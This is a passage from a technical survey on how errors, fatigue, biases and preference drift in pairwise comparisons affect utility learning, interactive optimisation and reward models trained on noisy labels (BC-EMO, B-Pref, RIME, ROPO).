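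Song and colleagues also prove that the best order for the examples depends on the learning rate, which matters for a program that updates after every answer. They consider a simple averaging rule with a squared penalty and steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the examples. The reliable examples should come first if the steps are small, because early examples then keep the most influence, and last if the steps are large, because later examples then outweigh earlier ones. A buyer who tires gives the reliable answers first, so small steps work better for that buyer.

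In practice nobody knows s. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) describes a way to estimate reliability without asking any question twice. The algorithm fits a model to everyone's labels, rates each worker by how often they disagree with it, refits the model using those ratings, and repeats. A program could rate the early and late parts of one person's session in the same way. But if a buyer's preferences had drifted, their later answers would also disagree with a model fitted mainly to earlier ones, and the program would discount the answers that best describe what the buyer now wants.

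### Mistakes that return when the question is repeated

The formulas so far treat each answer as independent of the others. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, show how much this assumption matters. Their program is given the positions of n candidates in a d-dimensional space. The person prefers candidates closer to an ideal point, which the program has to locate. All rankings consistent with this model are equally likely at the start.

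The program takes the candidates in random order and asks about a pair only if earlier answers leave the result open. If every answer is correct, the average number of questions needed to rank n candidates in d dimensions grows in proportion to d log n. Picking pairs at random takes far more questions. By the paper's formula, 100 candidates in two dimensions would require about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs for a 50% chance of a complete ranking.

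When answers are wrong with probability e, independently each time, the program can ask every open question R times and use the majority answer. For 100 candidates, Jamieson and Nowak's bound guarantees a perfect ranking with 95% probability if R is 32 and e is 0.1. At e = 0.3, the same guarantee requires R to be 128. This fourfold increase equals the ratio between 6.25 and 1.56, the two factors for the number of samples needed. Fewer repeats may be enough, so these numbers only indicate the scale.

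Repeating a question this many times could work with a crowd in which each person votes once, but a single buyer would remember the question or misjudge it the same way every time. Jamieson and Nowak call such errors persistent and show that they make it impossible to guarantee an exact ranking. Two rankings that differ only in the order of two adjacent items imply different answers to only one question. If the person always gets that question wrong, no other question can reveal the error, so no method can tell the two rankings apart with more than 1 − e confidence.

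An approximate ranking is still possible, because comparisons with other chairs can supply the missing votes. To decide between A and B, the program asks the buyer to compare each with a third chair. If the buyer prefers B to the third chair and the third chair to A, that counts as a vote for B. Chairs that really lie between A and B give the most useful votes. Near neighbours have few chairs between them, so the program sets a chair aside when there are too few votes. With errors that persist but are independent from pair to pair, Jamieson and Nowak prove that the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n as the number of chairs, n, grows. The guarantee holds with a fixed probability rather than near certainty, though repeating the procedure in different random orders can raise that probability.

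They tested the method on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were, and could not repeat any question. Using a two-dimensional map of the signals, the program asked about 14.5% of the pairs on average, and its rankings disagreed with 31% of the human answers. Rankings read directly off the map, which drew on all the data, disagreed with 23%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the map or the answers, and only a small part from asking fewer questions.

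A learner with a linear utility function gets similar protection with less effort, because it uses only the difference between two candidates. The program can offer a chair at €450 with quality 6.5 and another at €650 with quality 8.5, instead of asking about A and B again. The differences in price and quality are the same, but a buyer who misread the label on B has no reason to misread these. This does not help a buyer who reads every quality score as a mark out of 20, since that error affects the new pair too.

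### Random pairs and chosen pairs

Jamieson and Nowak look for a ranking of known candidates. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* considers candidates that the program has never seen. The utility function in its theorems is linear, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The paper separates the goal of predicting which of two new candidates the person truly prefers from the goal of recovering the weights.

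If pairs arrive at random and every answer is correct, the number of answers needed for prediction grows only in proportion to the number of attributes and the accuracy required. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, no method is guaranteed to learn efficiently from every possible source of pairs. The source might supply only near-ties, on which the person's answers are almost coin flips, and the number of answers needed then grows exponentially with the required accuracy. The paper shows that learning becomes efficient again if the pairs are spread out enough that near-ties are not too common.

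Even if a buyer makes no errors, random pairs may not be enough to recover the weights. Suppose one chair in every pair is both cheaper and better. The buyer will pick that chair however they weigh price against quality, so we can't learn the weights from their answers.

Surprisingly, random errors can make it possible to learn the weights here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the utility gap can be inferred from how often errors occur, and the gap depends on the weights. The paper proves that a reasonable number of answers is then enough to recover the weights, provided that the pairs differ in enough directions. If lapses cause some of the errors, the inferred gaps are wrong in the way the table above shows.

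A program that can design its own pairs does much better. If the answers are correct, it can run a binary search, asking questions that each split the remaining weights roughly in half, so the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the accuracy. When answers contain errors, the paper's algorithm asks each question many times. It follows a clear majority and treats the lack of one as a sign that the true weights lie close to the dividing line. This again requires independent errors, and the ability to construct a pair with any desired difference.

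With two attributes and standard Bradley–Terry errors, the formula in the proof calls for more than 20,000 repeats of each question to estimate the weights to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The number is this large partly because utilities in this setting run only from 0 to 1, so the person picks the best possible candidate over the worst just 73% of the time. Binary search also makes errors more likely, because the questions that best divide the remaining weights are near-ties, which people who follow the Bradley–Terry model answer least reliably. Slips that occur equally often on all pairs don't make these questions less reliable than others, so the value of choosing questions carefully depends on which kind of error the person makes.

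### Errors that lean one way

A mistake rate below one half preserves the order only if the errors fall equally on both candidates. Suppose that with probability b the buyer clicks on whichever chair is on the left, and otherwise answers normally. The left chair then wins with probability b + (1 − b)p, where p is its chance of winning when the buyer answers normally. If the program always shows A on the left and the preferred chair, B, on the right, A wins more often once b exceeds about 32%, and extra answers then make the program more confident in the wrong order. For two chairs only 0.1 apart in utility, a b of 5% is enough to reverse the order.

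Shuffling the positions solves this problem. When each chair is on the left half the time, A's overall chance of winning is b/2 + (1 − b)p, which is the formula for lapses. The lean becomes random noise, which the program can overcome with more answers. Fatigue may make shuffling more important as a session continues. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that annotators' runs of identical labels grew longer over successive batches, as if they were labelling automatically.

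Shuffling cannot remove a bias towards a feature of the candidates themselves, such as a familiar brand or a longer reply. The learner gives that feature extra utility. An average mistake rate can also hide the problem, because a rate of 10% overall can include a rate of 60% on one type of pair, where most recorded answers reverse the true preference. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to learn how the chance of a reversal varies from pair to pair. Its guarantee that this part of the model converges quickly requires an accurate reward model to begin with, but the answers are collected in order to learn that reward model.

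Some one-sided errors preserve the ranking but distort the estimated probabilities. Wang and Zaman describe people on the dating app Tinder who say yes to everyone to collect as many matches as possible. In their model, this raises every profile's acceptance probability from p to (p + ε)/(1 + ε). More popular profiles still score higher, but when ε is 1, a profile that attentive users accept 30% of the time has an acceptance rate of 65%, which would wrongly suggest that most people like it. If some profiles are shown to undiscriminating users more often than others, the ranking also becomes unfair.

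### Weak preferences or unreliable answers

Repeating a question shows how consistently a person answers it. A single answer cannot show whether they chose firmly or might just as easily have chosen the other candidate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. If all the pairs were alike and the two answers independent, that rate would mean people picked their usual favourite with probability 0.8 each time.

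How consistently a person answers does not show why their answers vary, though. A choice probability of 0.8 fits either a modest utility gap of 1.4 under the Bradley–Terry model with no slips, or an overwhelming preference with mistakes on one answer in five. To tell these apart, the program can include a few questions with an obvious answer, such as a choice between two chairs when one is much cheaper and much better. Errors on those questions must be slips or lapses, so their frequency gives an estimate of e. The program can then reverse the formula for mistakes. If a chair wins 68.5% of the recorded answers and e is 0.1, its true probability is (0.685 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.73.

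Even then, choices alone cannot separate the size of the random error from the scale of utility. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, call the two "not separately identifiable". A buyer with mild preferences who makes small errors can give the same answers as one with strong preferences who makes large errors. Chen and Liu estimate the size of the error by fixing the lowest utility at 0 and the highest at 1, but this scale is a convention and does not measure how strongly anyone feels.

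The ambiguity is harmless when a program ranks chairs for one buyer, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. It matters when a program combines several people's preferences or compares one person's at different times. If two annotators care equally strongly about opposite things, the one who answers more consistently appears to have larger utility gaps, so a program that adds up their fitted utilities favors that person's preferences. If one person answers less consistently as they tire, their preferences appear to weaken.

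Response times can help because they provide information that the choices lack. Wang and Zaman found that people usually decide slowly between options they value about equally, while disengaged people answer quickly whatever the options are. Inconsistent answers therefore suggest a weak preference if they are slow and inattention if they are fast.

Inconsistent answers may come from several sets of preferences rather than from errors around a single one. Chawla and colleagues test a rule that holds for any model with one utility per candidate and independent random errors. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A constant rate of mistakes or lapses cannot break this rule, because it pulls all three probabilities towards one half by the same factor. They put repeated comparisons to seven language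 models and found violations too large to be chance in nearly all cases, even when they held the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the language models' choices better than one noisy ranking did.

A buyer might put comfort first on some days and budget first on others, with perfectly consistent answers within each day. A program that fits one utility function to all the answers would estimate that the buyer answers noisily and has a moderate view of price, even though the buyer never holds that moderate view.

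## Tests with simulated decision makers in interactive optimisation

In interactive optimisation, the answers also influence which candidates the optimiser creates next, so an early error can affect every later question. Researchers usually study this with a simulated decision maker, a program that answers comparisons using a utility function they chose, sometimes with deliberate errors. Because they know this function, they can measure how far the final recommendation falls short of the best one.

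### BC-EMO with error-free answers

BC-EMO, the algorithm by Battiti and Passerini, searches for designs when several objectives conflict. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Chair C, with a quality of 9 for €800, would dominate a chair with a quality of 8 for €900. The Pareto front is the set of designs that no other design dominates. All four chairs are on it. In an engineering problem, the front can contain thousands of designs, and choosing among them requires the decision maker's preferences.

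The algorithm first evolves a population of 100 designs for 200 generations without asking the decision maker anything. In each generation it combines and mutates existing designs, then keeps a varied set of the least dominated ones. Next it picks a few undominated designs at random, asks the decision maker to rank them, and fits a utility function with support vector ranking. For the next 20 generations, this function helps decide which designs survive. The algorithm then asks about the designs that now score highest and refits the function to all the answers. After a set number of rounds, it stops asking and runs until generation 500.

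BC-EMO always keeps undominated designs first and uses the fitted utility function only to order designs within that group, which limits the damage from wrong answers. In the seven-answer example, one mistake made the program favour less of something the person wanted more of. BC-EMO is given the better direction on each objective from the start, so a bad fit could lead it to the wrong part of the Pareto front, but it would still favour undominated designs there.

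Battiti and Passerini tested BC-EMO on DTLZ1, DTLZ6 and DTLZ7, three artificial problems from a standard benchmark set. Each consists of formulas that turn a list of numbers into scores on two to ten objectives. The simulated decision maker had a linear utility function with random weights and never made a mistake. They measured error as the percentage by which the final design fell short of the one BC-EMO found when it used the true utility function.

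On DTLZ6, two rounds with at most 15 designs per round brought the median error below 1%, even with ten objectives. On DTLZ1, five designs were enough for up to four objectives. But with eight or ten objectives, the plotted errors stayed at 40% or more, so the algorithm could fail even when every answer was right. A second round of questions often improved the result, but a third added little.

The work for a person is greater than these numbers suggest, because Battiti and Passerini assumed a complete ranking in every round. Ranking 15 designs by pairwise comparison takes more than 40 answers on average, so two rounds take more than 80. Each ranking then gives the learner an order for all 105 possible pairs. When the answers are correct, the learner gains the extra pairs without further questions. But one wrong answer during the sorting can reverse several pairs, giving the learner a group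 of errors that are consistent with one another.

Battiti and Passerini also simulated decision makers who preferred a compromise between two objectives, which requires a curved utility function. When they restricted BC-EMO to linear functions, the error stopped falling at about 8% on DTLZ1 and 33% on DTLZ7, however many designs the decision maker evaluated. When cross-validation could choose a curved function, BC-EMO found the preferred design on DTLZ7 with fewer than ten examples. The linear function misdirected the search at the start, and further rounds did not correct it, partly because a linear function cannot represent a preference for compromise. The later questions also covered only designs from the region that already scored well under the learned function, which could happen after an early wrong answer too.

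The simulated person made no errors and C stayed at 100, so none of these tests measured robustness to faulty answers. Battiti and Passerini argued that the method could "potentially withstand" contradictory feedback, but left tests with noise to future work. A noisy test would need a smaller C and a different stopping rule, because the program ended the questioning early only if the fitted function predicted the answers perfectly.

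### Inattention and embarrassment

Campigotto and Passerini (2010), in *Adapting to a Realistic Decision Maker*, took up that work by measuring how inaccurate and contradictory answers affect the designs that BC-EMO finds. Campigotto's thesis from the same year attributes such answers in a simulated decision maker to occasional inattention, which corresponds to a lapse, and to "embarrassment when required to compare too similar solutions", which corresponds to indecision.

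The theory suggests that inattention is more harmful than embarrassment. If the decision maker feels embarrassed only when the utility gap is below 0.1, a wrong choice loses less than 0.1 in utility, whereas an inattentive person can pick the worst design over the best. Embarrassment should become more common as the search goes on, because BC-EMO concentrates on one region and shows increasingly similar designs. A lapse of attention probably does the most harm in the first round, because that round sets the direction of the search and its designs come from the whole front, so the utility gaps are largest.

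However, the experiment in the thesis chapter on BC-EMO is about changing preferences, not wrong answers. Campigotto also says that whether the simulated decision maker resembles a real one is "outside the scope of this work".

### A decision maker who changes preferences four times

Campigotto tested preference drift on a two-objective version of DTLZ6, whose Pareto front is in separate pieces. The search ran for 2,000 generations, and every 100 generations the simulated decision maker judged five or ten designs. The decision maker used five utility functions in turn, switching at generations 300, 600, 900 and 1,200. The first function was linear and the rest were curved. The sequence gave the first objective more and more importance, so the best design moved between pieces of the front.

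Campigotto extended BC-EMO to detect changes of preferences from a fall in accuracy. Before refitting the utility function, the program compares the existing function's accuracy on the new round of answers with its accuracy in the previous round. It treats a fall of more than 0.1 as a change of preferences and multiplies the weight of every earlier answer by one minus the fall. A fall of 0.2, for example, leaves each old answer with 80% of its weight. If the fall is 0.5 or more, the old answers lose all their weight.

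After detecting a change, the program also chooses the kernel and C from the latest answers alone. It replaces the population with random designs so the search can reach other parts of the front. Campigotto compared this version with the original BC-EMO and with a version that fitted the utility function only to the latest round. The errors below are medians over 500 runs.

| Version | Response to new answers | Error |
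|---|---|---|
| Original BC-EMO | Keeps every answer at full weight | Above 35% after the last change |
| Latest round only | Ignores all earlier answers | Above 30% from generation 900 to 1,200, then close to zero soon after 1,400 |
| Extended BC-EMO, ten designs per round | Discounts earlier answers and restarts the population when accuracy falls | Mostly within 10%, apart from a peak at generation 900 |

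The extended version clearly coped best, but the experiment does not show that discounting old answers was the reason. The version that used only the latest round also dropped the old answers, yet it failed to follow the second and third changes. Campigotto attributes the original algorithm's failure to a population trapped around the designs that were best under the first two utility functions, so restarting the population may have helped more than discounting did. Campigotto did not report results for a version that restarted without discounting, which would have settled this.

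### How fatigue can trigger the same rule

The existing model also predicts a tired decision maker's answers badly, and the extended program would respond as if the person's preferences had changed. Suppose the model is right and preferences stay fixed, but fatigue raises the mistake rate from 5% in the first round to 20% in the second and 35% in the third. Accuracy falls by 0.15 each time, so the program discounts the first-round answers twice and the second-round answers once.

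| Round | Mistake rate | Reliability (1 − 2e) | Weight after round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.3 | 1.00 |

For close comparisons, the best weights are proportional to reliability, so an answer from the first round should count three times as much as one from the third. This rule gives the first-round answer less weight than the third-round one. If the rounds are equally long, the weighted answers contain about 12% less information than they would with equal weights, and 25% less than with the best weights.

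The harm could be much worse if the decision maker began to click at random, because the program could delete the good answers and keep the random ones. After detecting a change, the program tests whether the refitted function can predict the latest answers, and it deletes all the earlier answers if the accuracy is below 0.5. Campigotto intended this for cases where the old questions came from a part of the front that revealed little about the new preferences. But if the latest answers were random, the accuracy would be around 0.5, so it would fall below the limit roughly half the time.

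The same accuracy figure could help distinguish fatigue from drift, because it measures how well the latest answers agree with one another. A safer program would discount the early answers only if the latest ones were consistent, and otherwise discount the latest ones.

Short rounds make any such test unreliable, though. If a person answers ten separate comparisons in each round, gets 10% wrong throughout, and neither tires nor changes preferences, even a perfect model's accuracy falls by more than 0.1 from one round to the next about 12% of the time. Each of these falls would set off a false alarm.

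### Newer algorithms and their error models

Several more recent studies do include wrong answers, but they define them in different ways.

| Study | How answers go wrong | Amount of noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escamocher and colleagues | Every answer has the same chance of being wrong | 0% to 25% | Best candidate found in 100% of runs up to 15% noise, 94% at 20% and 88% at 25% |
| Defresne and colleagues | Bradley–Terry model with ties | One unstated level | 2.2% of the best possible utility lost on computer configurations, 0.5% on routes |
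| Quadt and colleagues | Normal noise on the utility of each candidate | Several levels | Quality generally falls as noise rises, but moderate noise does little harm |

Escamocher and colleagues tested their method of counting contradictions with four attributes and 1,000 candidates. The method stops when all the sets of weights it has kept agree on the best candidate. At high noise levels this rule makes it stop too soon, and the researchers recommend keeping more sets. The method is fast enough for a live conversation. With 4,000 sets of weights it took about 0.04 seconds per question, while a program that maintained probabilities took between 2.6 and 5.5 seconds.

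However, a constant error rate makes the hardest questions unrealistically easy. As the plausible weights become more alike, the program may ask about candidates that the person values almost equally. A simulated person with a 10% error rate still answers 90% of these questions correctly, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model they would do little better than chance. Escamocher and colleagues count a run as a failure even if the program recommends a candidate only slightly worse than the best. With more realistic errors, the success rate would therefore probably fall sharply while the loss of utility stayed small.

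Defresne and colleagues measured the loss of utility directly. They simulated 20 people for each task, who answered 100 questions about computer configurations or about routes that differed in distance, duration, fuel use and other respects. Their program fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. On the configurations, it lost 2.2% of the best possible utility, compared with 4.9% for a method that maximises the margin, as support vector ranking does, and 6.6% for another older method. The test favoured their program because the simulated people made exactly the kind of errors it assumed. Since every run used the same error model, we can't tell how much of the 2.2% came from errors and how much from having only 100 answers.

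The advantage of Defresne and colleagues' program depended heavily on which questions it asked. When they combined the Bradley–Terry fit with the older method's way of choosing questions, the loss on configurations rose to 8.6%, worse than the older method with its own fit. The program normally divides candidate routes into clusters and picks two clusters at random, so the two routes in a question usually differ. Without this step, 98.3% of the pairs came from the same cluster, and the loss of utility rose from 0.5% to 13.5%.

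Ties explain only part of that increase, because they rose from 0.7% to 8.0% of answers. Most of it probably came from the other 92%, in which the simulated person chose between two similar routes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, many of those choices are nearly random, and even the correct ones give little information about the other candidates. A program that recorded ties but kept asking about similar pairs would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

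Quadt and colleagues simulate misjudgements by adding a separate random error to each candidate's utility. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the simulated person chooses wrongly 24% of the time when the utility gap is 0.1, 2% of the time when it is 0.3, and almost never when it is larger. Their conclusion that their algorithm and two others are "relatively robust" therefore applies to misjudgements on close pairs. It does not show how a few lapses on pairs with a large utility gap would affect the algorithms.

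Noise also affected how quickly the search should narrow. The algorithm has a setting that controls how strongly it concentrates on the region currently estimated to be best. With error-free answers, changing this setting from a moderate value to a very high one improved the average utility of the final candidates by 0.21 and worsened that of the best candidate by only 0.03. When the random errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the high value no longer improved the average, and the best candidate was 0.15 worse. A program that relies too heavily on early answers can exclude the best candidate before the person has seen it.

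Narrowing the search gave worse results even without noise. On problems with four objectives, the best candidate in the final population was 7% worse than when the same kind of evolutionary search ran without any preferences. For the two rival algorithms, it was 76% and 131% worse. The comparison favours the search without preferences, because the researchers used the true utility function to pick out its best candidate, which a real decision maker would have had to find among 96.

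### Giving the simulated person human biases

People differ from an ideal decision maker in more ways than making random errors. López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2015), in *Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO*, proposed testing algorithms on "machine decision makers" with biases and inconsistencies taken from earlier research on decisions, and demonstrated the approach on one interactive algorithm. They wanted the tests to be quantitative and repeatable, which is difficult with real people because they learn about the problem the first time they try it.

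Quadt and colleagues use a related family of utility functions, which Stewart proposed in 1996, drawing on psychological studies. Each objective has a reference level, and doing worse than that level matters much more than doing better. A chair buyer with a budget of €700 might care little whether a chair costs €500 or €600, but a great deal whether it costs €700 or €800. In two of the four versions, a wide range of compromises is almost equally good, and utility drops steeply once any objective is worse than its reference level.

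DT-EMOA, a rival algorithm that learns from the differences between the candidates in each pair, did poorly on these two versions. Among the three algorithms tested, its average rank for finding the best candidate was about 2.9, where 3 is the worst possible. The new algorithm, which learns from the candidates' actual values, averaged about 1.2. A model based only on differences cannot represent the preference of the buyer with a budget, because how much a €100 difference matters to that buyer depends on the prices themselves.

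Such a buyer can answer every question correctly and still appear inconsistent to a learner that fits a linear utility function. The learner would treat the answers it could not fit as noise, and a stronger penalty would only make it ignore them. For the same reason, a new pair with the same differences in price and quality is not always a good substitute for a repeated question. If one pair lies below the budget and the other crosses it, the buyer may rightly answer them differently.

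### What a simulated person cannot show

A researcher gives a simulated decision maker its utility function before the first question, so tests with one cannot show how often real people have no preference or form one while answering. The four preference changes in Campigotto's experiment came at fixed generations, regardless of which designs the program had shown. Real decision makers may change their minds because of the designs they see, in which case the program's choice of questions affects what they end up wanting.

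Simulated errors are also usually independent. When Escamocher and colleagues' program repeats a question, the simulated person has a new chance to answer correctly, and one of their proofs that the program eventually succeeds assumes that it can ask every question any number of times. Real people can repeat a mistake when asked again, so a simulation that doesn't model memory will overestimate the value of repeating questions.

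These tests also have no penalty for asking more questions. In the tests by Defresne and colleagues, the simulated people answered 100 questions, and the error model made their last answer as reliable as their first. With real people, a program that needs 50 questions might do better than one that needs 100, even if it does worse in simulation. Defresne and colleagues hope their work will lead to real-life testing, and Quadt and colleagues list experiments with real decision makers as future work.

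Simulations are most useful for predicting what would happen at a given error rate. Counting contradictions works very well if people answer 10% of questions wrongly, independently and regardless of difficulty, but it misses the best candidate about one time in eight if they answer 25% wrongly. To know which prediction applies, we need to measure how often people actually err and whether they err more as the questions go on.

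## Tests with corrupted labels in reinforcement learning and language models

Systems that train robots and chatbots on comparisons usually use neural networks, which can be flexible enough to memorise individual wrong answers. Errors may therefore do more harm than the formulas for simple models suggest. To test this, researchers take labels they treat as correct, reverse some of them, and measure how much worse the trained system performs.

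### From an assumed error rate to simulated teachers

Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose the 10% lapse rate in their 2017 reward model, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out. The 2022 paper's version of the model estimates the rate from the recorded answers.

B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, made it possible to test learners on answers with known errors. It has six simulated decision makers, called teachers, who compare short clips of a simulated robot using a known reward function. One answers perfectly, and each of the others has a single flaw:

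- The stochastic teacher errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.
- The mistake teacher reverses 10% of its answers.
- The equal teacher calls a tie when the rewards of the two clips are close.
- The skip teacher declines to answer when both clips are poor.
- The myopic teacher gives more weight to recent events. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of the 2017 method and a newer algorithm, PEBBLE, which lets the robot explore before the first question so that the clips show varied behaviour. Both did fairly well with perfect answers, ties and skipped questions, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports PEBBLE's scores with every teacher except the stochastic one. The walking scores below are total rewards, and the scores for the two robot-arm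 tasks are percentages of successful attempts.

| Teacher | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% reversed | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| Mistake, 20% reversed | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| Mistake, 30% reversed | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

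Ties and skipped questions did no harm. On four-legged walking, PEBBLE did better with them than with a perfect answer to every question, as Lee and colleagues had found. The hammering results varied so much between runs that a difference of 15 points could easily be due to chance. The myopic teacher lowered the score by 13% on two-legged walking and made little difference elsewhere.

Reversed answers did far more damage. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of answers on the button task, success at a 20% error rate rose only from 22% to 26%, far below the 93% achieved at 10%. Under the formula for random flips, doubling should have more than made up the difference, because a learner needs only about 1.8 times as many answers at 20% as at 10%. The formula assumes that errors average out, but a neural network trained repeatedly on the same answers can memorise the wrong ones. A poor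 reward model also makes the robot behave badly, so later questions compare clips of that bad behaviour.

### Filtering and reversing suspect answers

Neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorise the exceptions. RIME, a method proposed by Cheng and colleagues, uses this tendency to find suspect answers. If a partly trained reward model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 80%, it must give any reversed answer 20% or less, so a cut-off between these values separates the correct answers from the reversed ones.

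Each time new answers arrive, the program calculates the probability of every recorded answer under the current reward model. It keeps those above a cut-off, which is lenient at first and becomes stricter. It ignores most of the others but reverses any with a probability below one in a thousand. It then refits the reward model to the kept and reversed answers.

A reward model that starts out wrong will discard correct answers and keep mistaken ones. To reduce this risk, Cheng and colleagues train the model before the first question to predict the signal that rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations during early exploration. They tested the parts of the method with 30% of answers reversed and twice as many answers as in the table. On two-legged walking, PEBBLE scored 431, filtering and reversing without the early training scored 457, and the full method scored 741. On the button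 task, the corresponding success rates were 22%, 65% and 80%.

A simpler rule, which drops the worst-fitting answers up to a limit of 30%, reached 74% on the button task but only 572 on walking. This rule had an advantage because its limit matched the true error rate, which a designer would not normally know.

RIME relies heavily on what the reward model already predicts. In the tests with 30% errors, the cut-off settled at a probability of 38% for walking and 49% for the button task. By the end of the button task, RIME was ignoring nearly every answer that the model disagreed with, including any correct ones that the model had yet to learn from. The filter also can't identify errors on near-ties, because the model gives either answer a probability of about 50%.

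The method performed poorly at higher error rates. With 10,000 answers on two-legged walking, it scored 313 when 45% of the answers were wrong and 217 when half were wrong. Answers that are wrong half the time contain no information, so comparing the two scores shows that the method learned little at the 45% error rate.

Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. Each student gave 100 answers, in batches of ten, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE, and the robot learned to do several backflips in a row. In a simulated running task, RIME had failed with 40% random reversals, even with 10,000 answers. The tasks differ, but the students may also have disagreed with the experts mainly about close pairs, where errors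 do less harm than on obvious ones. Some of the disagreements may not have been errors, because the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip.

### Limiting the pull of a suspect answer

Instead of keeping or dropping each answer, a program can use a loss that gives an answer less influence as it becomes less plausible. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, do this for language models. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer, their loss is proportional to

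−log p + α(1 − p)

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The second term is at most α (14 in the main tests), and it dominates the loss except when p is very small.

The table compares the pull of a single answer under four losses. Pull is how strongly the answer pushes the fitted utility gap towards the candidate the person chose. Label smoothing, a common remedy for noisy data, treats each recorded choice as 95% certain. The ROPO column is scaled so that its largest value is 1.

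| Probability of the recorded answer under the model | Bradley–Terry | Label smoothing | 10% random answers assumed | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Label smoothing barely reduces the pull of an implausible answer, which helps explain why Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains from it and Cheng and colleagues found almost none. Lee and colleagues present their smoothing as following Christiano and colleagues (2017), but the earlier method adjusts the predicted probability instead of the label. That adjustment almost eliminates the pull of a very implausible answer (fourth column), so the poor results for smoothing are not evidence against the earlier method.

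The difference also matters for the seven answers in which one mistake on a lopsided pair outweighed six correct ones. Label smoothing still gives the weight w the wrong sign. The ROPO loss is lowest when w is about 1.9, which has the right sign. As with the lapse likelihood, though, a program that starts at w = 0 would stop at a value with the wrong sign, here about −0.14.

Liang and colleagues prove that a model fitted with only the second term in the loss would be unaffected by random reversals as long as fewer than half the answers were reversed, because it would learn only which reply usually wins. If 60% of annotators prefer one reply, the ideal fit predicts that everyone does, so it loses both the size of the utility gap and the minority's view. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary loss partly to reduce this effect.

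The full ROPO method alternates between training with this loss and discarding the 20% of comparisons that fit worst. For each discarded comparison, the language model writes new replies to the same prompt. ROPO then pairs these with the original replies, labels the originals as better, and adds the pair that fits best to the training data.

Liang and colleagues compared ROPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured each trained model's win rate, the share of its outputs that GPT-4 judged better than a reference text. In a summarisation test with Llama-2-7B, reversing 40% of the labels cut DPO's win rate from 57% to 35%, while ROPO's stayed at 79%. The win rate with Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss fell from 55% to 46%.

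ROPO's large lead before any labels were reversed needs explaining. Liang and colleagues attribute it to errors already present in the data, but the extra pairs are another possible cause. They measured the contribution of each part in a separate test on chat replies with the Mistral-7B model:

| Method | No labels reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% |
| New loss only | 89.2% | 86.3% |
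| New loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| New loss, filtering and extra pairs | 91.1% | 87.7% |

With the original labels, only the version with extra pairs beat DPO. With 40% of the labels reversed, the new loss accounted for most of the improvement, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. The filter was also imprecise. In the summary data, only 60% of the comparisons with the highest loss had labels that the researchers had reversed, compared with 34% when they ranked comparisons by DPO's loss.

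### Two experiments from 2026

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for errors that, unlike random reversals, are more common on some items than on others. The filter learns from labels on single replies, such as "helpful" or "unhelpful", not from pairs.

A fixed language model first turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The program then matches the recorded labels to the reward model's predictions in the way that gives the smallest total penalty. The penalty for a match is higher if the two texts differ or if the label and the prediction disagree. The program may leave a set share of the labels unmatched, and it trains only on the rest. If annotators marked a reply as unhelpful but the model predicts that very similar replies are helpful, matching the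 label adds a high penalty, so the program is likely to leave it out.

With 20% of the labels reversed, the method reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another. The best of fifteen rival methods achieved 0.066 and 0.062. But Pan and colleagues describe reversing labels at fixed rates that depended at most on whether the correct label was positive or negative, so the experiment did not test the method on the kind of error it was designed for.

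In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did use errors that depend on the pair. They studied how much a reward model improves with more comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the annotators, and much smaller models were trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then picked the reply it scored highest from up to 8,192 replies to a prompt, and the large model scored that reply.

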